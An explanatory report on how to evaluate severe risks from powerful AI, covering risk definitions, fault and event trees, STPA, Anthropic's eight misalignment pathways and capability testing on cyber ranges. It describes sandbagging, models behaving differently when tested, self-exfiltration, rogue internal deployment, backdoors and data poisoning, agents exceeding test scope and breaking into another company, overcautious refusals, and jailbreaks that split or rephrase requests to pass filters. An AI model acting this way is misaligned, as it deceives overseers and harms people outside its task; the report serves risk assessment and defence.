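# How to evaluate the risks of powerful AI systems before harm occurs

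## What a risk evaluation is and the terms it uses

Risk evaluation for powerful AI means finding out what harm an AI system could cause, testing how likely and how large that harm is, and stating the result so that someone can decide what to do. That person might work for a developer about to release a new model, a regulator, or a hospital considering giving the system access to its records. The evaluation focuses on severe harms, such as crippling cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and AI systems escaping their operators' control. People can cause these harms by misusing a system, but a system's own actions can also cause them without anyone intending harm. Evaluators try to assess these risks before the harm occurs, so they mostly reason about events that have never happened.

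### General-purpose models and agents

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can perform many kinds of task, such as drafting a letter, answering a chemistry question and writing software. Earlier AI programs did one thing, such as playing chess or ranking search results. An AI agent is a system built around a general-purpose model that also uses tools and acts on its surroundings, with little or no human oversight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives the examples of creating files, taking actions on the web and delegating tasks to other agents. An agent can log on to a computer network and try to get in, whereas a chatbot with the same model can only reply with text about how to do it.

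Developers train AI models on data instead of writing out the rules they follow. They start with a neural network, which is a very large set of simple calculating units in layers, and run huge amounts of text, images or other data through it. When the output is wrong, an algorithm slightly changes the strengths of the connections between the units (the "weights"). The trained model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output. It has no equivalent of the drawings from which an engineer can work out what load a bridge will bear. Models also gain abilities that their developers did not foresee. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) explained that a developer could unintentionally produce a model skilled in deception, cyber offence or weapons design. Developers therefore find out what a model can do largely by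 giving it tasks and watching how it performs.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts how two international standards define risk. ISO 31000, which covers organisations of every kind, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so opportunities count too. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the safety standard, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. AI evaluators need the safety definition, and a very clear account of it dates from more than four decades ago.

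Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that anyone who analyses a risk is answering three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each thing that can go wrong is a scenario, s, which comes with a probability, p, and a measure of the damage, x. The risk is the full list of these triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

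Suppose a developer has trained a new model, and a criminal group wants to use it for ransomware attacks, in which the attackers lock a victim's files and demand money to unlock them. A very short list for one year might look like this, using invented figures to show how the definition works.

| Worst attack of the year | Probability | Damage | Probability of at least this much damage |
|---|---|---|---|
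| A small firm loses its files for a week | 0.30 | $200,000 | 0.352 |
| A regional hospital chain shuts down | 0.05 | $20 million | 0.052 |
| A software supplier passes the infection on to thousands of customers | 0.002 | $5 billion | 0.002 |

The last column adds up the probabilities from the bottom row upward. Plotting it against damage gives what Kaplan and Garrick call the risk curve. They drew it partly to argue against a common formula, "probability times consequence", which they thought misleading. They preferred "probability *and* consequence". Multiplying each row's probability by its damage and adding the results gives an average of about $11 million a year, of which $10 million comes from the rarest row, but none of the years listed costs $11 million. A decision maker who sees only the average cannot tell a group that reliably does moderate harm from one that does almost none but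 might once do an enormous amount.

Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, the outcome of repeated trials, from probability, which for them measures a state of knowledge. They explain the scale with a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or less. This lets an analyst assign a figure such as 0.002 to a one-time event, including an attack that has never happened. It also makes risk depend on what the observer knows. In their example, a man in Los Angeles did not know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox, and would have sworn that reaching in for the post was safe. An outsider who has not seen a developer's test results is in a similar position.

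### From hazard to residual risk

A hazard is a source of possible harm, however likely that harm is. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the hazard is the ocean. The risk is great for someone crossing it in a rowboat but small for someone on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*, though the hazard is the same. In the ransomware case, the hazard is the new model's skill at breaking into networks.

That skill is a capability, meaning what a system can do when people set it up and prompt it to do its best. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which having a capability means that the system would reliably succeed if it "tried". A model that refuses every plain request for ransomware may still be able to write it, and a gang that finds the right wording can get it to do so.

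Propensity is what a system tends to do in given circumstances. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that more capability consistently improves performance, whereas too much or too little of a propensity can hurt it. Suppose the gang poses as a security firm and asks for code to break into a network it claims to own. A model that is too willing to help would provide the code, while one that is too cautious would refuse both the gang and a real security firm trying to find the hole first. Knowing that a model can write the code doesn't tell evaluators whether it is too willing or too cautious.

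An affordance is a tool, permission or form of access that lets a system act. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives email and cloud accounts as examples. A system without access to them cannot use the abilities that depend on them. Without either, the ransomware model can only give advice. Email lets it write to the victim's staff directly, and control of a cloud account lets it obtain the machines for the attack. Developers control some affordances, but the gang can add others by connecting the model to its own tools. That is a good reason to assess AI systems with their tools and interfaces rather than the model alone, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to examine propensities and affordances as well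 as capabilities.

A safeguard is a measure that makes harm less likely or smaller. A developer can filter dangerous requests and close suspicious accounts, and a hospital can keep good backups. The risk that remains after all of this is the residual risk. Kaplan and Garrick wrote the relation as risk = hazard ÷ safeguards. The equation can't be used for calculation, but it correctly shows that adding safeguards never reduces the risk to zero. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes get harmful output past an AI model's filters by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

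### Why a high score is not yet a risk

Suppose the model solves nine out of ten problems on a hacking test. The developer then has good evidence of a hazard, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes capabilities as "only the source of risk". It estimates the risk of a cyberattack from the number of groups that carry out that type of attack, the number of attempts each group makes in a year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage when an attack succeeds. The hacking test provides evidence only about the chance of success at the steps that resemble its problems.

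A model that scores nine out of ten could have very different effects on the group's chance of success. Suppose a ransomware attack takes five steps (getting in, gaining an administrator's rights, spreading through the network, locking the files and collecting the money), and the group has a 50% chance of completing each step it reaches. On average, one attempt in 32 would succeed. If the model made getting in certain and changed nothing else, one attempt in 16 would succeed. If it made the first four steps certain, one in two would. The model could also make no difference, either because the group could already buy equally good tools from other criminals or because the model refuses to help.

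Murray and colleagues aim to express risk as a probability of harm, such as the percentage chance that cyber attacks cause more than a given sum in damage per year. They estimate this by combining how often attacks start, how likely they are to succeed, and how much harm they do. Most of the information needed is about criminals and their victims, which tests of the model don't provide.

Scores can also mislead about the model itself. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. This harm is much milder than ransomware, but anyone who looked only at the benchmarks would have missed it.

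### Why reactors and aircraft are easier

The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues convert this into one catastrophe in 114,155 aircraft years. According to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid even one specific harmful behaviour.

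Risk estimates for AI systems are hard to check because there is little data on harm directly linked to these systems. Murray and colleagues note that biological weapons are a partial exception, because the absence of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the estimate. The best AI systems also improve from month to month, and each new model makes some of the evidence about the last one out of date. A nuclear reactor, by contrast, keeps roughly the same design for decades, so experience with it accumulates.

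A risk evaluation also has to consider how people use the system. Classical risk analysis assumes that analysts can list the ways of failing in advance, which Jackson and colleagues think is reasonable for machines with well-understood parts and a known range of operation. A general-purpose model has no such range, so its evaluators have to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses. Ziosi and colleagues judge the methods for doing this immature, because a system's abilities depend on the prompts, the tools and the other software around it. Users also keep finding tricks that no designer had in mind. For example, researchers got past some models' safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

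The last difficulty has no real counterpart in engineering, where a steel vessel under pressure behaves the same in a laboratory as in a power station. Models, however, have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and experimenters have observed sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. A reassuring result may therefore come from a safe model or from one that behaves differently when it detects a test.

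### From reactor studies to whole companies

Nuclear engineers also once had too few accidents to estimate risk by counting them. The Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, used fault trees and event trees instead. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of these methods. A fault tree starts from a disaster, such as damage to the reactor core, and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could produce it. An event tree starts from one mishap and follows it forward, branching wherever a safety system works or fails. With either method, analysts replace one unobservable catastrophe with many small events whose probabilities they have some hope of estimating.

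Critics replied that the list of scenarios is never complete, and that they were worried about the accidents nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list is never complete, but denied that this counted against reactors in particular, since an analysis of any alternative would also be incomplete. They proposed adding a category for "other" and asking what probability it deserves, given that nothing in it has happened so far. Looking back later, Garrick still considered incompleteness the criticism that stood out most. The "other" category is harder to apply to AI. Years of operation without a surprise are real evidence that the category's probability is low for a reactor, but a model released last month has no such record.

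Outside tests of the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities began in earnest with GPT-4. In August 2022, OpenAI started recruiting outside experts to probe the model, and its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also describes a preliminary evaluation by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. ARC examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concluded that it probably could not yet do so. ARC also worked with Anthropic on its model Claude. In *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations we did with GPT-4*, Barnes explained that ARC tested models it thought too weak to pose very large risks because the situation could change quickly.

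ARC's evaluation team later became a separate organisation, METR, and widened what it evaluated. In October 2025 and March 2026, METR published reviews of Anthropic's own assessments of the risk of sabotage by its models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) then covered four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI in their own work. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly could start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. That conclusion depends on what a company lets its agents do and how closely its staff watch them, so nobody could have reached it by testing a single public model.

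### The order of work

An evaluation has five stages: identify, test, estimate, judge, and report. For the ransomware model, the evaluators would first identify who might attack with its help and by which routes. That account is the threat model, and each route, written as a sequence of steps, is a risk scenario. They would then test how well the model can help with the steps where its help could matter, how readily it gives that help, and how well the filters block it. From the results and what they know about ransomware groups, they would estimate how likely each scenario is and how much harm it would do. Someone then has to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, preferably against a threshold, which is a level set before anyone saw the results. The report gives the finding and the reasons for it to whoever must act on it.

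The names of the stages vary. In the international standards that Ziosi and colleagues follow, "risk evaluation" means only the judging stage, with planning at the start of the process and mitigation at the end. AI researchers often use "evaluation" to mean only the tests. The process may also run more than once. Under the European code, as CSET describes it, a provider has to repeat it until the model reaches an acceptable level on every risk the provider has identified.

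## Risk scenarios: working out what could go wrong

An evaluation begins with a threat model. AI evaluators borrow most of their methods from safety engineers and computer security specialists, who have done similar work for decades. Some methods start from the harm, some from an early mishap, and others from a grid of attackers and victims. They turn up different scenarios, so it makes sense to use more than one.

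### Fault trees: from the harm back to its causes

To draw a fault tree, an analyst first picks the disaster, which engineers call the top event, and then works out what would have to happen to cause it. For the ransomware gang, suppose the top event is that one hospital chain has to close for weeks. The gang would have to lock the hospitals' files, and the backups would have to be useless. Both are necessary, so an AND gate joins them. To lock the files, the gang has to get into the network and then spread through it, so another AND gate joins those two steps. The gang could get in several ways, such as through a deceptive email, a stolen password or a flaw in outdated software. Any one of these is enough, so an OR gate joins them. The analyst keeps breaking events down until it is possible to estimate how likely each one is.

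The finished tree shows the "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of events that would cause the disaster. This tree has three, one for each way in, and all three include useless backups. Keeping a backup offline would therefore block every route in the tree, while a better email filter would block only one.

The tree can also be used to estimate the probability of the top event. Suppose that in a given year the gang has a 10% chance of getting in by email, 5% by stolen password and 2% through the software flaw. If these are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98), or about 16%. If the gang then has a 30% chance of spreading once inside, and there is a 20% chance that the backups are useless, the top event has a probability of about 1%. If an AI model wrote emails convincing enough to raise the chance of getting in by email from 10% to 30%, the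 probability of the top event would rise to about 2%.

That calculation changes only the email figure, so it probably underestimates the risk. A model that writes good emails may also help the gang find and delete the backups, in which case its chances would improve at both branches.

### Event trees: from the first mishap forward

To build an event tree, suppose a hospital employee opens the gang's attachment, giving the gang control of one computer. Three defences could still limit the damage: security software that isolates the computer, staff who notice the spread and cut the network, and backups. The tree therefore has four possible outcomes, depending on which defence works first or whether all three fail. For illustration, assume the defences have an 80%, 50% and 70% chance, respectively, of working when needed.

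| What happens after the employee opens the attachment | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The software isolates the computer, and one person loses an afternoon's work | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| The software misses it, but staff cut the network, and some departments lose a day | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Staff are too late, but the backups work, and the hospitals close for two days | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7 | 0.07 |
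| The backups fail too, and the hospitals close for weeks | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.03 |

Unlike the fault tree, the event tree separates small harms from large ones. It can also show how AI could affect what happens after a break-in. Suppose the model doesn't make the gang any better at getting in, but an agent built on it spreads through the network in minutes instead of days. Staff might then cut the network in time in only 10% of cases, and the chance of the worst outcome would rise from 3% to 5.4%.

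Both trees start from an event that somebody has already thought of. If nobody proposes "the gang infects a software supplier" as a top event, building the hospital's tree more carefully won't reveal it.

### Dividing a domain by actor, target and method

A team can find more starting points by dividing the whole domain into a grid. For ransomware, the actor could be a lone amateur, a criminal gang, a government or an AI agent acting without anyone's instructions. The target could be a small firm, a hospital chain or a software supplier, and the method could be email, a stolen password or a software flaw. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. The team can strike out the many that are dull or implausible, but only after looking at each one. Capable models are a reason to keep a combination that might have seemed absurd a few years ago, such as an amateur infecting a software supplier through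 an unknown flaw.

Security specialists have catalogues that help to fill in such a grid. MITRE ATT&CK lists techniques that real attackers have used, and STRIDE sorts threats into six types, such as tampering with data and denying people a service. But Jackson and colleagues point out that the designers of these frameworks had in mind human attackers with fairly stable abilities. The frameworks don't cover AI systems that act as attackers themselves, or show how a particular AI capability opens up a particular route of attack. Analysts therefore have no comparable catalogue for the fourth actor in the ransomware grid.

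A grid is also complete only along the lines that its authors drew. This one has no place for a harm without an attacker.

### Leveson's method: accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that many accidents in complex systems happen even though every part works as designed. NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is a well-known example. Its landing legs and software each met their specifications. Investigators thought the most likely explanation was that the legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which engineers knew could happen, and that the software treated this as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

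Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller receives. For every control action, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller

- fails to take it,
- takes it when it is unsafe,
- takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or
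- stops it too soon or continues it too long.

Suppose the hospital's backup program copies all files every night, overwriting the previous night's copies. If the gang locks the files in the evening, the program will replace the good copies with locked ones. An analyst who wrote "backup program fails" in a fault tree would miss this, because the program hasn't failed. Similarly, if the AI developer's filter checks one message at a time, the gang could split its work into forty harmless-looking requests from several accounts. The filter may classify all forty correctly and still let the gang get its ransomware.

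A real test in 2026 partly fits this pattern. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, as was then their standard practice, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general releases. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The model's conduct was itself a failure, so this isn't a pure example, but checking the set-up for incorrect settings would have found nothing.

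STPA needs a diagram of who controls what. A developer can draw one for its own company, but not for every setting where customers will use its model.

### Anthropic's eight pathways

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this kind of work for misalignment inside organisations. It considers a model that uses its powerful access within an organisation to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions. The report gives eight pathways by which this could lead towards catastrophe, and they fall naturally into pairs.

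| Aim or effect | Pathway | What the model would do |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker safety research | Diffuse sandbagging | Put less than its full effort into safety research in general |
| | Targeted undermining | Spoil particular safety projects, for example by altering a result |
| Help for later models | Code backdoors | Hide openings in software for a future misaligned model to use |
| | Poisoned training data | Plant material that would make future models misaligned |
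| Escape from control | Self-exfiltration | Copy its own weights to outside computers and operate from there |
| | Rogue internal deployment | Keep running inside the company without staff knowing |
| Harm through other organisations | Other AI developers | Undermine research at another company with large resources |
| | Major governments | Undermine the decisions of a government that uses it |

None of the eight is a catastrophe in itself. For example, a model that poisons training data causes no immediate harm, but the data could make a later, more capable model dangerous. This is an advantage of the list, because many different disasters could begin with a model escaping its developer's control, and someone who can prevent the escape doesn't need to predict which one would have followed.

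The list has changed over time. Anthropic's first attempt was a pilot report on the model Claude Opus 4. Samuel Bowman, who worked on it, writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) that the work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and produced nine "representative" pathways. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) narrowed the scope by concentrating on use inside Anthropic or a major government. By February 2026, the company had nearly the present list of eight, plus a section on "Other pathways".

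The list is meant to cover only deliberate harm by the model, so it excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. It also excludes an ordinary ransomware attack by a gang, because that kind of misuse is a different threat model. The August report has no core threat model for cyberattacks at all. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds this odd, but he accepts that there is a case for leaving out attacks that are not catastrophic enough on their own.

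### The completeness argument

A developer with a list of scenarios will want to use it to reach a conclusion about the total risk. The argument runs as follows:

1. The listed scenarios cover most of the risk.
2. Each listed scenario is unlikely, or safeguards would stop it.
3. Therefore, the total risk is low.

Most of Anthropic's case on misalignment supports the second premise. For instance, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be able to misbehave without leaving evidence. Even if such arguments hold for each pathway, the risks still have to be added up. If eight scenarios each have a 1% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens could be nearly 8%.

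The first premise is harder to establish and easy to misread. Suppose that a system without safeguards carries 100 units of expected harm, of which 90 come from listed scenarios and 10 from others. If the developer then builds safeguards that remove 99% of the listed harm, 0.9 units remain from the list and 10 from everything else. The list covered 90% of the original risk but covers only about 8% of the residual risk. The conclusion therefore depends more on unlisted scenarios as the developer does better on the second premise.

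General safeguards weaken this result. If a company monitors everything its agents do, the monitoring may catch an unlisted kind of sabotage as well as a listed one. So a developer that has shown its list covers "most" of the risk still needs to show either that the unlisted harm was small to begin with, or that its safeguards would work against that harm too.

Anthropic defends the first premise in Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient". The company essentially argues that it thought hard about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, that these eight pathways are the plausible ones it found, and that it has an answer to each. This argument takes about two pages of a 186-page report, while the argument that models are unlikely to be able to misbehave covertly takes about nine.

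Mowshowitz thinks the list is useful but rejects Claim 7, using an idea from machine learning. Developers test how well a model handles new problems by keeping some out of its training, as a "held out test set", because success on problems it was trained on proves little. Anthropic wrote down eight dangers and then worked out how to deal with those eight. Even if its answers are all good, outsiders would learn very little from them about how well its defences would work against a danger nobody had prepared for.

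He also thinks the threat model concentrates too much on intended harm, since a model can do great damage while pursuing some other goal. He gives the example of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while undergoing evaluation in 2026. He argues that much of the harm was incidental.

The objection is a good one, but the list still has some value as evidence. Anthropic picked the eight pathways that seemed most plausible, so if its staff have any skill at this, the dangers they missed should on average be less likely than the ones they found. However, we don't have a measure of that skill.

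### Checking and extending a list

The natural reply to Mowshowitz is that a list can be revised, and that a specific list at least gives critics something to correct. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, defend specific lists more generally. They reject the assumption that rogue agents bring endless risks, and think the best approach is to identify particular risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and build defences against each.

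Their own experience supports both sides. They admit that their earlier work paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are still developing and evaluating a model. They have corrected this, so the list could be extended. But they did so after agents under evaluation had broken into other companies' systems, and a risk evaluation is meant to find such problems beforehand.

Outside reviewers can sometimes find scenarios that a developer missed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined a different part of Anthropic's February report, on the danger of AI taking over AI research. It identified a route that the company's argument had left out, in which AI speeds up research enormously before it can replace researchers entirely. How much reviewers can find also depends on what they see. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section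 in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the August report to work from, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who work from the developer's text start with the developer's list of scenarios, which makes it harder to think of others.

Ideally, a second team would write its own list before seeing the first. The overlap then gives a rough idea of how many scenarios both teams have missed, by the same method that ecologists use to count fish. If one team finds 8 scenarios and the other finds 10, with 5 in common, the second team has found five eighths of the first team's list. It may therefore have found about five eighths of all the scenarios, which puts the total at 16. Together the teams have 13, so perhaps 3 are missing. This assumes that the teams work independently and that all scenarios are equally easy to think of. People with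 the same training tend to overlook the same things, so the true number missing is probably higher.

A company can also check its own records for unexpected AI behaviour. Anthropic's automated monitors search its internal use of AI for several broad kinds of misbehaviour, such as sabotage and attempts to avoid monitoring, and for anything that contributes to the eight pathways. Mowshowitz suggests also flagging anything the monitors can't interpret. This would take staff time, since most odd behaviour is harmless, but it's one of the few ways to notice a danger that nobody has identified.

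### Searching for unlisted risks

Two proposals from 2025 try to make the search for missing scenarios more systematic. The first, by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and co-authors, adapts the nuclear industry's probabilistic risk assessment to AI. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors start with the features of the AI system rather than with well-known attacks. They work through these features under four headings: capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances and the areas of life the system could affect. For each feature, they ask whether it is a bottleneck for some harm, how it interacts with the others, and what could go wrong if the system is good or bad at it.

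The last question is easy to overlook. In the ransomware case, a model can be dangerous even if it is bad at writing encryption software, because it might produce ransomware with a broken key. A hospital could then lose its files for good even after paying.

Assessors then trace routes forward from the system's features to harm in society, and backward from the harm to the features that would make it possible, much as in event trees and fault trees. They place each risk in a band instead of giving an exact probability, record their assumptions and uncertainty, and combine the results in a report card.

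Jackson and colleagues call this method robust and defensible, but Wisakanto is one of them, so their verdict isn't independent. Their description of the method also includes no case in which it found a hazard that a simpler list had missed. Like the grid, it plausibly has an advantage, because people who have to consider every box will consider some they would otherwise have skipped. It also shares the grid's weakness, since it will miss any danger that depends on a feature outside the four headings.

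In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) rely on imagination instead. They sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. They aim to move as many as possible from the third group to the second. They also warn of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience.

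This approach to risk scenarios follows the example of terrorism insurance. The US government requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never occurred. One exercise described a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11:00 on a Tuesday morning. The bomb contained 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and a light wind was blowing from the southwest. Insurers had to estimate the property damage, the lost business and the claims from injured workers.

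For AI, one team would write scenarios in this sort of detail. A separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision makers would receive a summary. The teams would then repeat the process, each learning from the other's results. Separating the two jobs makes sense because people who have spent weeks on a vivid story are poorly placed to judge how likely it is. The detail can also show that a frightening scenario needs several improbable things to happen at once, so the method could lower an estimate as well as raise it.

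The paper supports the proposal with a mathematical model. In its simplest form, the total loss by time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. To use the formula, an analyst needs to know how large the losses could be, and therefore what could go wrong. Take the supplier attack from the earlier ransomware table, with its probability of 0.002 a year and its damage of $5 billion. There is a 98% chance that a ten-year record would contain no such attack. An analyst who relied on that record would put its expected cost at zero, when the right figure is $10 million a year.

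Carpenter and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, their process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than history alone. History alone is a weak baseline for AI, because developers already list catastrophes that have never happened. A comparison with a list like Anthropic's would be more useful. The gain also depends on the underwriters' accuracy. If they put the probability of the supplier attack at 0.02 instead of 0.002, the estimated loss becomes $100 million a year, which is further from the truth in dollars than an estimate of zero. The insurance precedent shows that companies can produce such figures when a government asks for them, but nobody can check the Atlanta estimates because the bomb never went off.

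To test both proposals, organisers could ask assessors who know nothing of later events to apply each method to an AI system as it stood a year or two ago, and ask another team simply to list scenarios. They could then count how many of the incidents that followed appeared in each set. The test would reveal little about the rarest catastrophes, but it would give developers their first real evidence of how much their lists leave out.

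## Capability: what a system can do and what a failed test shows

Capability tests help show which steps of a risk scenario an AI system can carry out. A success is stronger evidence than a failure. If a model takes over a test network, it can take over networks of that kind. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but the testers may also have given it poor instructions, too little time or a broken tool. Developers often want to use failures as evidence of safety, so they have to rule out these other explanations.

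### Four kinds of test

The cheapest way to test a model is to give it questions with known answers, such as what a given error in a program would let an attacker do, and have a computer mark the replies. However, a ransomware gang needs help carrying out an attack, and a model can answer every question about networks and still fail to navigate one, so a high score is weak evidence of danger. A very low score is somewhat better evidence of safety, because a model that can't answer basic questions will probably also do badly at the harder work of an attack.

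Agent tasks cost more. They give the model tools and a goal that a program can check, such as making a piece of software run faster. In security tasks called "capture the flag", the model has to exploit a flaw to reach a hidden string of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) moved beyond public puzzles of this kind because they were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring that real defenders use.

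AISI instead built simulated networks known as cyber ranges. These can contain several operating systems, a realistic layout and defensive software, so the model has to link many steps together. A range gives much stronger evidence about a whole attack, but the latest one took AISI five months to design, build and secure.

Expert probing relies on skilled people who work with the model for days or weeks and change their approach when something fails. OpenAI did this with GPT-4. In a more recent exercise, AISI had its own engineers and security staff spend two weeks using various models to look for misconfigurations in a staging version of its research platform. They found and fixed several real problems. Experts can discover abilities that nobody had written a test for, but their results are hard to compare between models because another team might have tried different things. (Trials that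 compare people working with and without a model measure uplift, which is a separate question.)

### From a failed test to a claim of safety

Suppose a model fails all ten of its attempts to take over a test network. Its developer concludes that the model could not bring about the scenario in which a hospital chain closes for weeks. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The scenario requires a particular ability, such as taking over a network without human help.
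2. The test measures that ability.
3. The testers' elicitation brought out the model's best performance.
4. The model was not holding back.
5. The ability will not improve after the test, through new tools or further training.

If the evaluators are 90% sure of each premise, and their doubts are independent, they can be only 59% sure that all five are true. The failed test therefore supports the developer's conclusion much less than ten failures out of ten might suggest. The remaining 41% is not the chance that the model is dangerous, since the model could be harmless even if a premise is false.

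### Other routes to the same harm

A threat scenario may not require the ability that a model failed to show in a test. For example, a gang can use a model that gets stuck halfway through an attack on a network if a gang member can take over at that point.

AI research provides a real case. Many evaluators worry about a model that could do this research without people, because progress might then become too fast for anyone to control. In September 2026, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR then did a broader study using far more internal information. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that study found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. METR had found that Anthropic's February report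 omitted a route in which AI speeds up progress before it fully automates research, and a doubling would be a step along that route.

Evaluators usually fix this by testing for the least ability that would make a difference. In the hospital scenario, they would test each step separately and with a person available to help, as well as the whole attack.

### Tests that measure something else

A model may fail because the test differs from the scenario in some way that matters. Two evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show how much the choice of target can affect the result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% success on short network-attack challenges and 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. That failure might have reassured a company with good security.

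AISI then tested the same model, GPT-6 Astra, on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls. The model took over the network in all 11 completed runs. The two results are compatible, because the targets were different and nobody was defending Zero Energy during the attack. But the claim that the model "cannot attack hardened targets" was clearly narrower than it seemed.

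Evaluators can reduce this problem by basing several different tests on the threat model. They should also check that skilled people can pass the tests, because if no human expert can complete a task, a model's failure may only show that the task is broken.

### Getting the system's best performance

Elicitation is everything testers do to help a model succeed, such as improving its instructions, giving it suitable tools and letting it try again. Testers also have to distinguish refusal from inability. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting those refusals as failures would make the newer model look less capable at cyberattacks. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) avoided this problem by using versions with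 the cyber safeguards disabled. Its results therefore show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

Time limits can also hide an ability. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's median time to take over Zero Energy was 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after one day, it would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures. The median run cost $429, so a criminal gang could easily afford to run the model for that long.

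The number of attempts also matters. Ten failures in ten attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as 26% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Even a 5% success rate would be alarming, because a gang that used the system to attack 20 hospitals would have a 64% chance of getting into at least one.

Testers can't prove that they have found a model's best performance, but they can check whether they are still getting closer to it. If the score was still rising with added time, money or attempts when they stopped, they stopped too early. A sensible minimum is to spend as much effort as the attacker in the threat model would.

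This effort is of limited use against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, because the model may do so whatever tools it has. One warning sign is a score out of line with the model's other scores. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra reached 100% on two kinds of challenge but scored 52% on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Evasion may be harder to learn, so the gap isn't evidence of sandbagging, but a careful tester would investigate it.

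### Changes after the test

Developers often keep training a model after the first tests, and users connect it to tools that the testers never tried. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of its 10 runs. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that AISI then tested a newer version of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the improvement could be luck. But the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no previous model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts.

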